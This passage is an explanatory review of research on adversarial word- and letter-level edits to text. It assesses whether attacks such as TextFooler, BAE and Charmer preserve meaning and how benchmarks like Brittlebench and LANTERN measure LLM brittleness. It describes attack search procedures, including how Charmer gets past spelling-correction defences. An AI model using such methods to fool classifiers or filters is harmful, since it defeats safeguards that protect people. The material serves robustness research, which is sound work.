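|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | word embeddings | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | BERT | 3% | 55.4% |

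Both studies rank the algorithms in the same order, but they support very different conclusions about TextFooler. Perhaps 4% of its attacks preserve the meaning, but people label its altered reviews almost as accurately as unedited ones (the three-point gap is not statistically significant). Both findings can be true because a text can lose some of its meaning and still express the same opinion. In one example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". Most readers would still recognise this as praise, although a careful rater would say the meaning had changed.

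A perturbation test is fair as long as the correct answer stays the same. Most of TextFooler's reworded reviews meet that standard, so a classifier that gets them wrong has made a real mistake. People did little better than chance on BAE's reviews, so those are not a fair test. This casts some doubt on the 22 points that Qwen2-7B lost when Dubrovsky and colleagues used BAE to reword exam questions. Their stricter rule, which required two other models to still answer correctly, offers some protection, because those models would probably have answered wrongly too if the rewording had changed the correct answer.

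Readers can often still judge a review's sentiment after a word is changed, because several words usually point the same way. An exam question may depend on a single word, so the 85.9% does not necessarily apply to other kinds of test. Replacing only a few words does not guarantee that a text keeps its meaning either. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the share of replaced words did not affect whether people chose the right label, although people found texts with more replacements less clear.

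Other results also favour word replacement. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators gave 85% of sentences the same sentiment before and after a synonym swap. The figure was 71% for sentences that a search had already altered once to make them vulnerable. Zhu and colleagues report that their own raters accepted at least 85% of the prompts in *PromptRobust*, but the other 15% could still matter a great deal. If 15% of word-replacement prompts were also unacceptable, and each reduced the model's score to zero, they would account for 0.15 of the average drop rate of 0.33, or almost half. The drop rate for the acceptable prompts would then be only about 0.21. Damage varied widely between prompts, so an acceptance rate needs to come with separate drop rates for accepted and rejected prompts.

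### Why similarity scores let bad replacements through

One film review in the data of Morris and colleagues praises a director who "uncovers a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue". TextFooler replaced "powerful" with "pompous" and "intrigue" with "plots", and BERT's prediction changed from 99.1% positive to 59.2% negative. The new prediction was reasonable, because calling a story pompous is a criticism. The attack still counts as a success and lowers the model's accuracy, so a model that ignored the new word and kept answering "positive" would have scored better.

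TextFooler's filters missed this replacement because similarity scores leave out much of what a reader uses to judge meaning. For example, the word embeddings behind these scores are the same for every sense of a word. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example "I highly recommend it". WordNet offers "commend" for this sense of "recommend", and "urge" and "advocate" for the sense in "the travel agent recommends not to travel". Only "commend" suits the review, but a program that ignores senses could choose any of the three.

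To find out how common the problem is, Chiang and Lee sorted 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in news reports. About 20% were synonyms for the sense the original word had in the report, and 75% were synonyms for a different sense of that word. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word. In one report, "around the world" became "around the cosmos", and "blood" became "lineage" in a passage about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood.

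The other algorithms start from even weaker lists of candidate words. Chiang and Lee collected the top 30 candidates for words that TextFooler had replaced. On average, fewer than one of the 30 was a synonym for the original word in the sense used: 0.22 when the candidates came from word embeddings, and 0.08 or 0.14 when they came from BERT, depending on whether BERT could see the original word. Between 27 and 29 had no relation to the original in WordNet. This is a harsh standard, because WordNet doesn't list every word that would fit a given sentence, and a program, not a person, decided each word's sense. But with so few good candidates, whether the changed text keeps its meaning depends almost entirely on the filters.

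Chiang and Lee then tested the two usual filters separately. They rated the word-level score on a scale where a perfect filter gets 1 and, by their account, a random one gets 0.5. The score separated right-sense synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, at 0.98, because TextFooler uses embeddings whose designers had pushed antonyms apart. It reached only 0.63 when separating right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms, which nobody had pushed apart in the same way.

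A sentence-level score condenses a whole passage into one list of numbers. Two passages that differ in a few words get nearly the same list, because most programs that produce these lists were not trained to tell near-identical sentences apart. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with their antonyms, the similarity fell about as much as it did with synonyms. After they put random common words in up to ten places, it was still roughly 0.8, and many algorithms set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower. BAE requires 0.936 and still received the worst ratings from people. An algorithm that relies on this score alone can therefore accept a text that means the opposite of the original.

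Small changes can also add up. The version of TextFooler that Hauser and colleagues ran compared each new text with the previous version instead of the original, so the text could drift further from the original with each change. When they made every comparison with the original, the success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news topics and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. Chiang and Lee describe TextFooler as comparing with the original, so implementations may differ.

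The human ratings also matter for newer models, because people rated the edits, not the classifiers. If TextFooler changes what a research paper claims, a different score from GPT-4o for the edited version may be correct.

### Fewer edits, but sounder ones

Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's filters until human raters were satisfied. They raised the minimum similarity between two words to 0.9, from 0.5 in the version they started with (Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7). They also set the minimum similarity between two texts at 0.98 and added a grammar checker. On the three datasets that people judged, the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18. The attack's success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

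Stricter filters greatly raise the accuracy measured after an attack. With TextFooler's usual filters, 85% of attacks on long film reviews succeed, so a classifier that labels 90% of those reviews correctly would drop to about 14% accuracy. With the stricter filters, 13.9% of attacks succeed and its accuracy would be about 77%. Most of the difference comes from the word-level filter. When it was removed, the success rate rose back to between 53% and 87%.

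The loose filters count edits that change the meaning, and the strict ones reject some good edits, so neither 14% nor 77% is quite right. Hauser and colleagues note that their raters accepted some replacements with similarity scores well below the strict filters' minimums. Some valid attacks still pass the strict filters. In one review, TextFooler had first changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens". Under the strict filters it found "some clever traits" instead, which also changed BERT's answer. In another review, replacing "film" with "films" changed the classification of "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" from negative to positive.

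Chiang and Lee view the edits that pass the filters less favourably. Many only change the form of a word, as when "vote" becomes "voted" in a headline about a recall vote. High similarity thresholds favour such edits because two forms of one word have very similar embeddings. The grammar checker was meant to reject them, but when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into sentences it had passed as correct, it reported fewer than one error per sentence. Readers can still follow these texts, so they are valid for a perturbation test even though they are not good English.

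Results from Hauser and colleagues also suggest that successful attacks partly reflect a classifier's unfamiliarity with rare words, rather than a failure to understand the text. On news topics, the words that TextFooler removed had appeared a median of 736 times in the classifier's training texts, while the words it inserted had appeared only 18 times. The words BERT-Attack inserted were much less rare, with a median of 344. Training the classifier on texts with randomly chosen similar words substituted in reduced TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 52% on news and from 90% to 30% on Yelp.

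#### What AdvGLUE rejected

AdvGLUE, the collection on which Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4, contains only items that passed both filters and human review. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) altered items from five language tasks with 14 methods and discarded most of the results. An altered item first had to make three models answer wrongly, and word-level edits could change no more than 15% of the words. Five trained crowd workers then labelled the item, which was kept only if at least four of them chose the original label.

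About 90% of the altered items failed, and researchers often take this as a measure of how many edits damage the meaning. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which describes a similar procedure for Tibetan, repeats the figure in that sense, as does the summary of the AdvGLUE paper itself. But the breakdown later in the AdvGLUE paper shows that automatic filters removed 60–80% of the items, either because the edit did not fool all three models or because it changed too many words. Neither reason shows that the correct answer had changed. Of the items that crowd workers saw, 30–40% were rejected because the workers disagreed with each other, and another 20–30% because the majority chose a new label. The human rejection rate was therefore between 50% and 70%, which is still high.

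The remaining items are hard for models. Six models averaged 86% to 93% on the original tasks but 34% to 61% on AdvGLUE, which includes some items written by hand. Some edits therefore mislead models while preserving meaning, but items that had to fool three models to be included cannot show how common such edits are.

These items also allow a fairer comparison between word and letter changes because people have checked them. Averaged over the six models, accuracy was about 56% on TextFooler's items, 60% on BERT-Attack's and 57% on items with misspellings. In *PromptRobust*, replacing words lowered accuracy much more than changing letters did, but that gap is missing here. This may be because some of the word replacements in *PromptRobust* changed the task, though the two studies also tested different models and altered different parts of the prompt.

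### Letter-level edits

Readers can often recover a misspelled word, in which case the meaning hasn't changed. They can tell that "a powerfull story" was meant to say "powerful", but they can't tell that "a pompous story" originally did. Agreement among AdvGLUE's crowd workers provides some evidence for this. The table shows how well they agreed on the labels of altered items before any filtering, measured by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

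| Task | Misspellings (TextBugger) | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Inference between sentences (RTE) | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Duplicate questions | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Does this sentence answer the question? | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Workers agreed most on misspelled items in every task, but 0.5 is only moderate agreement. In the last row, they agreed little more than chance would predict, whichever of the three algorithms was used.

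Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, argue that researchers abandoned letter-level attacks too early. Their algorithm, Charmer, puts a space at each position in the text, between letters as well as in place of them, and measures how much the model's error grows. It then takes the most sensitive positions, tries every permitted character there, keeps the single most damaging edit and starts again until the model's answer changes. On the news-topic task, with BERT as the target, it compared with other algorithms as follows:

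| Algorithm | Kind of change | Success rate | Characters changed | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | letter-level and spacing changes | 98.5% | 3.7 | 0.95 |
| DeepWordBug | letter-level change | 60.5% | 11.8 | 0.78 |
| TextBugger | letter-level change | 50.9% | 19.8 | 0.90 |
| TextFooler | word replacement | 79.0% | 53.2 | 0.84 |
| BERT-Attack | word replacement | 29.9% | 20.7 | 0.93 |

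Charmer also succeeded more than 95% of the time against Llama 2 and Vicuna, two chat models used as classifiers. Researchers had earlier neglected letter-level attacks partly because spelling-correction programs seemed to stop them. With such a program in place, a previous letter-level attack had succeeded only 0.96% of the time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that this defence depends on assumptions about attackers, such as that they won't add or delete spaces. Dropping just one of these assumptions raised the success rate to 98%.

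Most readers could plausibly still understand a news item with fewer than four changed characters. Chiang and Lee showed that the kind of sentence-level program used to score similarity here barely distinguishes a synonym from an antonym, so a score of 0.95 for Charmer against 0.93 for BERT-Attack is weak evidence that Charmer preserves meaning better. Counting changed characters also favours misspellings, because replacing a word usually changes most of its letters.

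Changing only a few characters doesn't guarantee the same meaning either. Changing one letter turns "the ending is not good" into "the ending is now good", and readers have no misspelling to correct. Charmer's rules permit this edit, and a search for the largest error is likely to pick it. Misspellings keep the meaning only if readers can undo them, as Morris and colleagues note. "Pnalet" is easy to repair, but if every word in a question has its letters in random order, a person may not be able to answer it either, so a model's wrong answer is weak evidence of how well it understands ordinary questions.

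Dyrmishi and colleagues left letter-level attacks out of their study because people notice misspellings easily. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants a human reader to miss the changes, but not for a test of understanding. Word replacement is also noticeable. Their participants judged 60% of the altered reviews to be the work of a computer, compared with 21% of the originals.

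## Experiments with random changes, scored by right and wrong answers

To estimate how much ordinary mistakes lower accuracy, researchers randomly alter words in questions with fixed answers and count how many the model gets right before and after. Accuracy usually falls by less than ten points in these experiments, whereas searches for damaging edits brought some models close to zero. The types of edits that do the most damage also differ. In *PromptRobust*, replacing words did more damage than changing letters, but in the largest random experiment, misspellings lowered every model's accuracy by several points and paraphrases had almost no effect on most models.

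### Six edits under one label

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues edited the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (word problems), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They tested two commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) and six open models (three from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and three from Meta's Llama family). GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its scores are lower than it can achieve.

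The 15 edits form four groups:

- The "word-level" group contains typos, deleted common words, split words, merged words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of extra spaces. It does not include synonym replacement.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds text, such as a persona for the model or an emotional appeal.
- Paraphrasing uses another model, GPT-4o, to change a question's words, its sentence structure, or both freely.

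For each group of edits, Romanou and colleagues report the drop from the worst one. The worst word-level edit lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.49 points and GPT-5's by 9.32, while the worst paraphrase lowered them by 0.38 and 5.66. This measure puts the word-level group at a disadvantage, because its six edits are more likely to include a very damaging one than the paraphrase group's three. It also doesn't show that the worst word-level edit was extra spaces for Claude but typos for GPT-5. The appendix lists every edit separately, and the table below shows the drop in percentage points for four of them in tests without solved examples.

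| Model | Clean score | Typos | Common words deleted | Runs of extra spaces | Paraphrase with different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 4.28 | 4.56 | 6.49 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 73.97% | 9.32 | 8.34 | 4.50 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 5.05 | 1.47 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50% | 8.50 | 5.94 | 1.23 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71% | 9.27 | 6.84 | 2.49 | 0.56 |
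| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 6.99 | 5.49 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.67% | 7.08 | 6.39 | 5.56 | −1.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.48% | 9.32 | 6.15 | 9.42 | −2.73 |

Deleting common words, the only true word-level change in the group, lowered every model's score by at least 4.5 points, and typos lowered scores slightly more for every model except Claude. The last column is the closest the study comes to synonym replacement, and only GPT-5 lost a point or more. But GPT-4o chose the new words to fit the sentence, and random synonyms often don't fit. Romanou and colleagues also suspect that a model's paraphrase may be easier for other models to read than the original, which could explain why two Llama models improved.

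The extra spaces that hurt Claude's performance most may also have split words. The main text describes them as spaces between words, but the listed settings give each character a 10% chance of being followed by one to ten extra spaces. If that includes characters inside words, about a third of five-letter words would be split.

Ten of the 15 edits lowered GPT-5's score by between 3.55 and 5.66 points. One of the ten was spaces around punctuation, which lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. Only padding left GPT-5's score almost unchanged. Part of this loss probably has little to do with the particular edit and may come from a difference between runs. Typos and deleted words lowered GPT-5's score by about four to five points more than those ten edits did on average, and this extra loss is close to what Claude lost from typos and deleted words.

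The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues recalculated them for random selections of the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the worst word-level drop was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

Solved examples in the prompt reduced the damage in *PromptRobust* but gave mixed results here. With examples, the accuracy lost to typos fell by one to three points on the Llama models, changed little on the two smaller Qwen models, and rose from 7.54 to 18.26 points on Qwen3-32B. Examples can make up for a garbled instruction but can't restore a missing or misspelled word in a question.

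### Whether the questions stayed answerable

Romanou and colleagues checked whether questions still had the same answers after the four riskiest edits: typos, deleted common words, merged words and split words. They had GPT-5 compare 100 edited questions with the originals for each edit on each benchmark, 2,400 in total. It found only five in which the edit had destroyed crucial information. In one kind of failure, the edit broke up a phrase such as "greater than". In another, deleting "of" or "to" made the relation between two quantities unclear.

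Three human experts judged a smaller sample of 35 questions per combination. Their verdicts matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases, which Romanou and colleagues present as strong agreement. But GPT-5 flagged only 0.2% of the questions it judged. If it flagged a similar share of the experts' sample, the experts must have flagged about 6%. The experts also agreed with each other only 89% of the time, which would be hard to explain if they had almost never found a problem. The sample may have included deliberately damaged questions, as the researchers' separate check of paraphrases did, and this could explain the figures.

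At a failure rate of 6%, a model that answers 79% of clean questions correctly and can only guess among four options on the damaged ones would lose about 6% × (79 − 25), or roughly 3 points, from the damaged questions alone. That would be a large share of the 4.28 points Claude lost with typos. The paper doesn't report how many questions the experts rejected, so it is unclear how much of the loss damaged questions explain.

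### Separating hard questions from unstable answers

To measure the flips that an average drop hides, Romanou and colleagues record every answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then split the variance of these numbers into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D])}_{\text{differences between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)]}_{\text{changes within a question}}$$

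*Y* is the recorded number, *D* is the question and *P* is the edit. The first part is large when a model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second is large when the model answers the same question correctly in one version and incorrectly in another. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

| Question | Clean | Typos | Words deleted | Extra spaces | Share right | Variance within the question |
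|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

If the model answers a question correctly in a share *p* of its versions, the variance for that question is *p*(1 − *p*). These variances, shown in the last column, average 0.125. The variance of the four shares (1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0) is also 0.125, so the total is 0.25 and the brittleness score is 50%. Accuracy is 50% in every version, so a test that compared only averages would have found no effect.

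In the real data, differences between versions of the same question made up roughly half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures cover all the edits, including padding and personas, not just changes to words. They are also shares of a total that can be very small, so a brittleness score needs to be read alongside the number of answers that changed. Suppose a model always answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other two right in half of their versions. Its brittleness score is about 51%, even though the edits affect only two questions.

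### Changes in ranking

Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each edit. A single edit changed the order in 63% of cases. This can mean only that two neighbouring models traded places, so they calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same. With six models, one swap between neighbours lowers it to 0.94. The correlation averaged 0.82 for typos and 0.80 for deleted words, equivalent to about three such swaps. For padding with line breaks, it averaged 0.63.

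However, none of the six word-level edits changes the order of these models when scores are averaged over the six benchmarks. Most of the reshuffling therefore happens on single benchmarks, where two models may be so close that rerunning the same clean questions could also swap them. The commercial models, which the 63% leaves out, provide a clearer example of a real change. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B had almost the same clean average, but Claude was 4 points ahead with typos and 5 points behind with extra spaces.

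### Failures without misunderstanding

Adding quotation marks lowered some models' accuracy more than any change to words did. With five quotation marks at each end of the prompt, Qwen3-8B lost 16.5 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 21.6, roughly twice as much as with typos. The 21.6-point drop is the largest in the main results and matches the figure of about 21% in the paper's summary. The question was intact, so these models must have been reacting to something other than its meaning. The same reaction may explain part of the losses from typos.

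Romanou and colleagues found another such failure when they asked two of the open models to write short computer programs. Word-level edits reduced Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied broken words from the prompt, such as "numbe r" for "number", into their code. The logic was often sound, but a program with a broken variable name doesn't run. On maths problems, where a stray space in the answer matters less, the same group of edits lowered the two models' scores by 14.9 and 3.2 points.

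Reasoning step by step before answering might help a model work out what a garbled question means. Romanou and colleagues tested this by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 with and without such reasoning on questions with typos, deleted common words and extra spaces. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 92.00% to 89.21%, a drop of 2.79 points. With reasoning, it fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a drop of 2.38 points, which is about 15% smaller (the paper gives 17%, which comes from dividing the difference by the smaller drop).

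Both drops are well below the 4.28 to 6.49 points that Claude lost under the same edits in the main results. This analysis probably gives every question equal weight, so the large benchmarks count for more. It also leaves out questions where a program could not extract an answer. Some of the loss in the main results may therefore come from unreadable answers rather than wrong ones.

Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only when the edits don't damage the reasoning too. They had GPT-5 rate Claude's reasoning from 0 to 100, and edits lowered the average from about 89 by two to three points. Reasoning that led to correct answers tended to get higher ratings. But GPT-5 could see the correct answer when it rated the reasoning, so it may have given higher marks to reasoning that pointed towards that answer.

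### Equal shares of altered words, unequal damage

The default settings in *Brittlebench* make its edits hard to compare. Each word has a 50% chance of a typo, but only a 30% chance of being split or merged. If the word-deletion edit removes every common word, "Which is the largest planet in the solar system?" becomes "largest planet solar system?", which has lost five of its nine words but is still easy to answer.

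Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, controlled the share of altered words. They gave 10, 30 or 50% of the words in each question a typo (as in "slmeone"), a doubled letter ("diividend") or a missing letter. These are all letter-level changes, and the study did not test synonyms. It covered 12 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, so all of them are much smaller than the leading commercial models. Averaged over the 12 models, accuracy on MMLU fell from 59.4% by the following number of points:

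| Edit | 10% of words | 30% of words | 50% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Missing letter | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Doubled letter | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Every model lost accuracy at every step as the share of words with typos rose. With half of the words altered, typos reduced accuracy more than twice as much as doubled letters did. Doubling a letter in 50% of words even reduced accuracy less than putting typos in 30%. A typo replaces a correct letter with a wrong one, while doubling a letter keeps all the original letters in order. Since the effects of two such similar edits differ this much, altering the same share of words can't make typos comparable with synonyms or deletions.

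Tests that put "typos in half of the words" can differ in how many letters they change per word. *Brittlebench* also specifies a 50% chance for each character. If this applies to every letter of a chosen word, a six-letter word would get three wrong letters on average, enough to make many words unrecognisable.

Which words are changed also matters. Removing "the" rarely affects an answer, but removing "largest" makes the planet question impossible to answer. Researchers could compare kinds of edits fairly by adjusting the intensity of each kind until people answer the altered questions equally well. Neither Romanou and colleagues nor Kodavali and Singh did this.

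### Hard questions that look robust

On GPQA, Kodavali and Singh found no clear trend. They suggest that the difficulty of the questions outweighs the effect of minor errors in the text. A simpler explanation is that the 12 models had little accuracy to lose, since they averaged 30.4% on the clean questions, only about 5 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

On MMLU, the models scored 34.4 points above chance, and typos in half of the words removed 6.1 of those points, or 18%. The same proportional loss on GPQA would be about 1 point, and the measured loss was 0.6. Proportionally, the typos may therefore have done nearly as much harm on GPQA as on MMLU, with a smaller drop in score because the models had so few points above chance to lose.

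Results for Microsoft's Phi-4, the model whose score could fall furthest, support this reading. It scored 41.3% on clean GPQA questions and 1.6 to 4.5 points lower on all nine altered versions. A model's clean score can also be too high by luck, which would make its scores on altered questions look like losses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, has a clean GPQA score of 34.4% in one of the paper's tables and 31.9% in another, a gap as large as most of the effects in question.

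Romanou and colleagues found what looks like the opposite for GPQA: more than half of the variance came from changes within questions. They interpret this as a sign that models have become similarly competent and now differ in their sensitivity to wording. That may be true of MMLU, but guessing could explain the GPQA result equally well. When a model is nearly guessing, almost any edit can change its answer. Many answers then change while accuracy stays near chance, so the model's average score looks stable even though its individual answers are not.

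A faulty clean score can also make a model look robust. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, Google's small model Gemma-2-2B scored 7.4% on clean questions and 22.2% when a tenth of the words contained typos. Kodavali and Singh count it among the most robust models. Typos are unlikely to triple a model's accuracy, and 7.4% is below the 10% expected from guessing, so something probably went wrong in the clean test. As the share of words with typos rose to 50%, the score fell to 20.8%, much as other models' scores did.

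### Changing the answer options

Kodavali and Singh also left the questions alone and changed one of the answer options. The table shows the average accuracy of the 12 models on MMLU.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.4% |
| A wrong option becomes "None of these" | 62.1% |
| A wrong option becomes "All of the above" | 45.8% |
| A wrong option becomes "Both A and B" or similar | 38.2% |
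| The right option becomes "None of these" | 17.3% |

The last change tests sensitivity because it makes "None of these" the correct choice. Accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models systematically chose one of the remaining wrong answers. Phi-4 answered 70.1% of the questions correctly with typos in half of the words but only 33.8% when the right answer was missing, so its tolerance for typos is weak evidence of an ability to reject three false statements.

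Models' habits with certain answer options may also affect scores. On MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories, most models were more accurate when "None of these" was made the right option. Kodavali and Singh report that with only two or three options, models tend to pick "None of these" or "All of the above" regardless of the alternatives. A model with this habit can score well or badly without comparing the options with the question.

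### Synonyms beside deletions and symbols

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, divided long prompts into a role for the model, a directive (which includes the question itself), background information, rules for the output format, and examples. They changed one part at a time by replacing 10% of its words with synonyms from WordNet, deleting 10% of its words, or inserting symbols such as "#" at 10% of the positions.

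They ran these prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B. The tasks were checking answers to biomedical questions, translating Latin, working out how many steps would make a password strong, and writing code. An edit counted as successful if the output lacked the correct answer, if a translation scored below 20 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with a reference translation), or if GPT-4o judged the code wrong. The table shows the average success rate.

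| Edited part | Symbols inserted | Synonyms | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| Directive | 60.4% | 59.7% | 61.3% |
| Background information | 54.8% | 55.2% | 55.5% |
| Output format | 52.8% | 53.6% | 53.7% |
| Examples | 52.7% | 53.2% | 54.4% |
| Control | 54.2% | 54.7% | 54.7% |

The control edits changed no meaningful part of the prompt, yet they were counted as successful more than half of the time, so the success rate seems to include tasks that the models would have failed anyway. Editing the directive raised the success rate 5 to 7 percentage points above the control, and editing any other part raised it by at most about one. In any given part of the prompt, the three kinds of edit were almost equally harmful.

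Zheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that changes to meaning, such as synonyms, are more effective than changes to form, such as symbols. They also report separate results for the 20% of altered prompts whose perplexity rose the most. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, so this filter keeps the strangest prompts, although the paper presents it as a way to keep plausible ones. Among these prompts, synonyms in the directive succeeded 65.0% of the time, less often than symbols (67.6%) or deletions (69.4%).

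Of these studies, this experiment compares random synonyms with letter-level changes most directly, and it shows no clear difference. But it can't isolate the effect of replacing a word while keeping its meaning. Chiang and Lee found that only about a fifth of the WordNet replacements in their sample matched the original word's sense, so many of the synonyms in this experiment may have changed the instruction.

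### Two names for the same drug

A drug's brand name and generic name refer to the same medicine. Patients may say "Advil" or "Tylenol", while a textbook uses the generic names ibuprofen and acetaminophen. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) had physicians match brand names with generic names, then swapped them in MedQA and MedMCQA, two collections of medical exam questions. *When helpfulness backfires*, a later study, uses the same list of names and describes it as 550 common drugs with one brand name for each generic name.

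Accuracy fell by 1 to 10% across the models. The substituted name refers to the same drug, so these losses are stronger evidence of a real weakness than losses from WordNet synonyms. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that one cause is that the test questions appear in widely used training data. A model that has memorised a question and its answer may not recognise the question when the drug has another name, in which case its score on the original questions partly measured memory.

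However, generic drug names often end in letters that reveal the drug's class, such as "-pril" or "-olol", while brand names usually don't. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports that the open model Olmo 3 showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51–59% of the drugs tested, and that its answers for another 12–18% seemed to depend on these word parts. *What's in a Name?* (2026) reports that models also give answers typical of a drug class when asked about invented drugs whose names contain such parts, and that some treated "tablecillin" as a plausible medicine.

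Replacing a drug's generic name with its brand name can remove a clue contained in the word's ending. If the model then answers wrongly, its earlier right answer may have come from that ending rather than from knowledge of the drug. A typo elsewhere in the question would not reveal this shortcut, because it would leave the ending intact.

### Typing errors that people make

Romanou et al. and Kodavali and Singh generated their typos by program instead of collecting them from users. Real typos follow patterns, and *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) describes four common types: hitting a neighbouring key instead of the right one, hitting a neighbouring key along with the right one, missing a key, and swapping two letters, especially when different hands type them. The study simulates typos using each language's keyboard layout,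 which makes them more realistic than random letters would be.

The number of errors matters too, because people correct many of their mistakes before they send a message. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (2025) describes a simulated typist matched to records of human typing. When it typed carefully and could correct itself, its final sentences contained 0.07% missing letters, 0.11% wrong letters and no swapped letters. If these are shares of all characters, about one five-letter word in a hundred contains an error. When the researchers matched the simulation to records from more careless typists, it left more errors.

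Even the lightest setting in *LANTERN* damages about ten times as many words as the careful typist does, and the default in *Brittlebench* damages about fifty times as many. Typos in 10% of the words lowered the MMLU scores of the 12 models in *LANTERN* by an average of 1.6 points. If the loss shrinks in proportion to the number of errors, the careful typist's errors would lower the scores by less than 0.2 points.

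## Experiments with open questions, scored by a reward model

An answer to a multiple-choice question shows only which option the model ranked first. Suppose a model gives the correct option, B, a probability of 90% on a clean question. Garbling the question lowers this to 40% and raises each of the other three options to 20%. The model still answers B, so its accuracy doesn't change, although B's probability fell by more than half.

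Wang and colleagues designed their study to avoid this weakness. They argue that an edit can affect a model without making it choose a wrong option, and that a one-word answer shows little of what a text-generating model can do. They therefore asked open questions and had a reward model grade the complete answers. In the abstract of a 2023 workshop version, they write that a model's understanding of questions is "not entirely encompassed by individual words or letters". "Letters" here refers to answers such as "B", not to letter-level edits, although they did test misspellings.

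A full answer can also show how a model misread a question. When Wang and colleagues asked "what is the meaning of veronica in english?", the answer from the model Beaver-7B described a female name meaning "true image". When letter errors turned the name into "vejonica", the answer described a small village in Serbia. With four options to choose from, including "true image", the model might still have picked the right one. But full answers also vary in length, detail and style, and these differences may have nothing to do with understanding, so the method works only if the reward model can distinguish them from misunderstandings.

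### How TREvaL works

Wang and colleagues call their method TREvaL, short for "Reward Model for Reasonable Robustness Evaluation". They used Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had typed into Google. They ranked the questions by the length of Beaver-7B's answers and selected 1,000, to avoid questions with short, clear-cut answers. They then replaced words with supposed synonyms, swapped words or misspelled them, each at three intensities.

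Seven models answered the clean and the altered questions. Llama-7B and Llama2-7B had only been pretrained, which teaches a model to continue text. Alpaca-7B is Llama-7B after supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. Beaver-7B is Alpaca-7B after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. The other three were Llama2-chat models of different sizes, with both kinds of fine-tuning. All seven date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

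A reward model scored each answer for helpfulness, and a separate cost model scored it for harm. Wang and colleagues converted both scores to a scale from 0 to 100 and calculated drop rates.

### Most of the loss comes from misspellings

The table shows the drop rates in helpfulness reported in the 2023 version of the study, averaged over the seven models. The brackets show how many of the eight words in the question about Veronica each edit affected.

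| Intensity | Misspelling | Swapping | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0% (4 words) | 0.5% (none) | 0.4% (none) |
| 20% | 15.3% (5 words) | 3.6% (2 words) | 1.9% (1 word) |
| 33% | 24.4% (6 words) | 5.2% (4 words) | 3.7% (1 word) |

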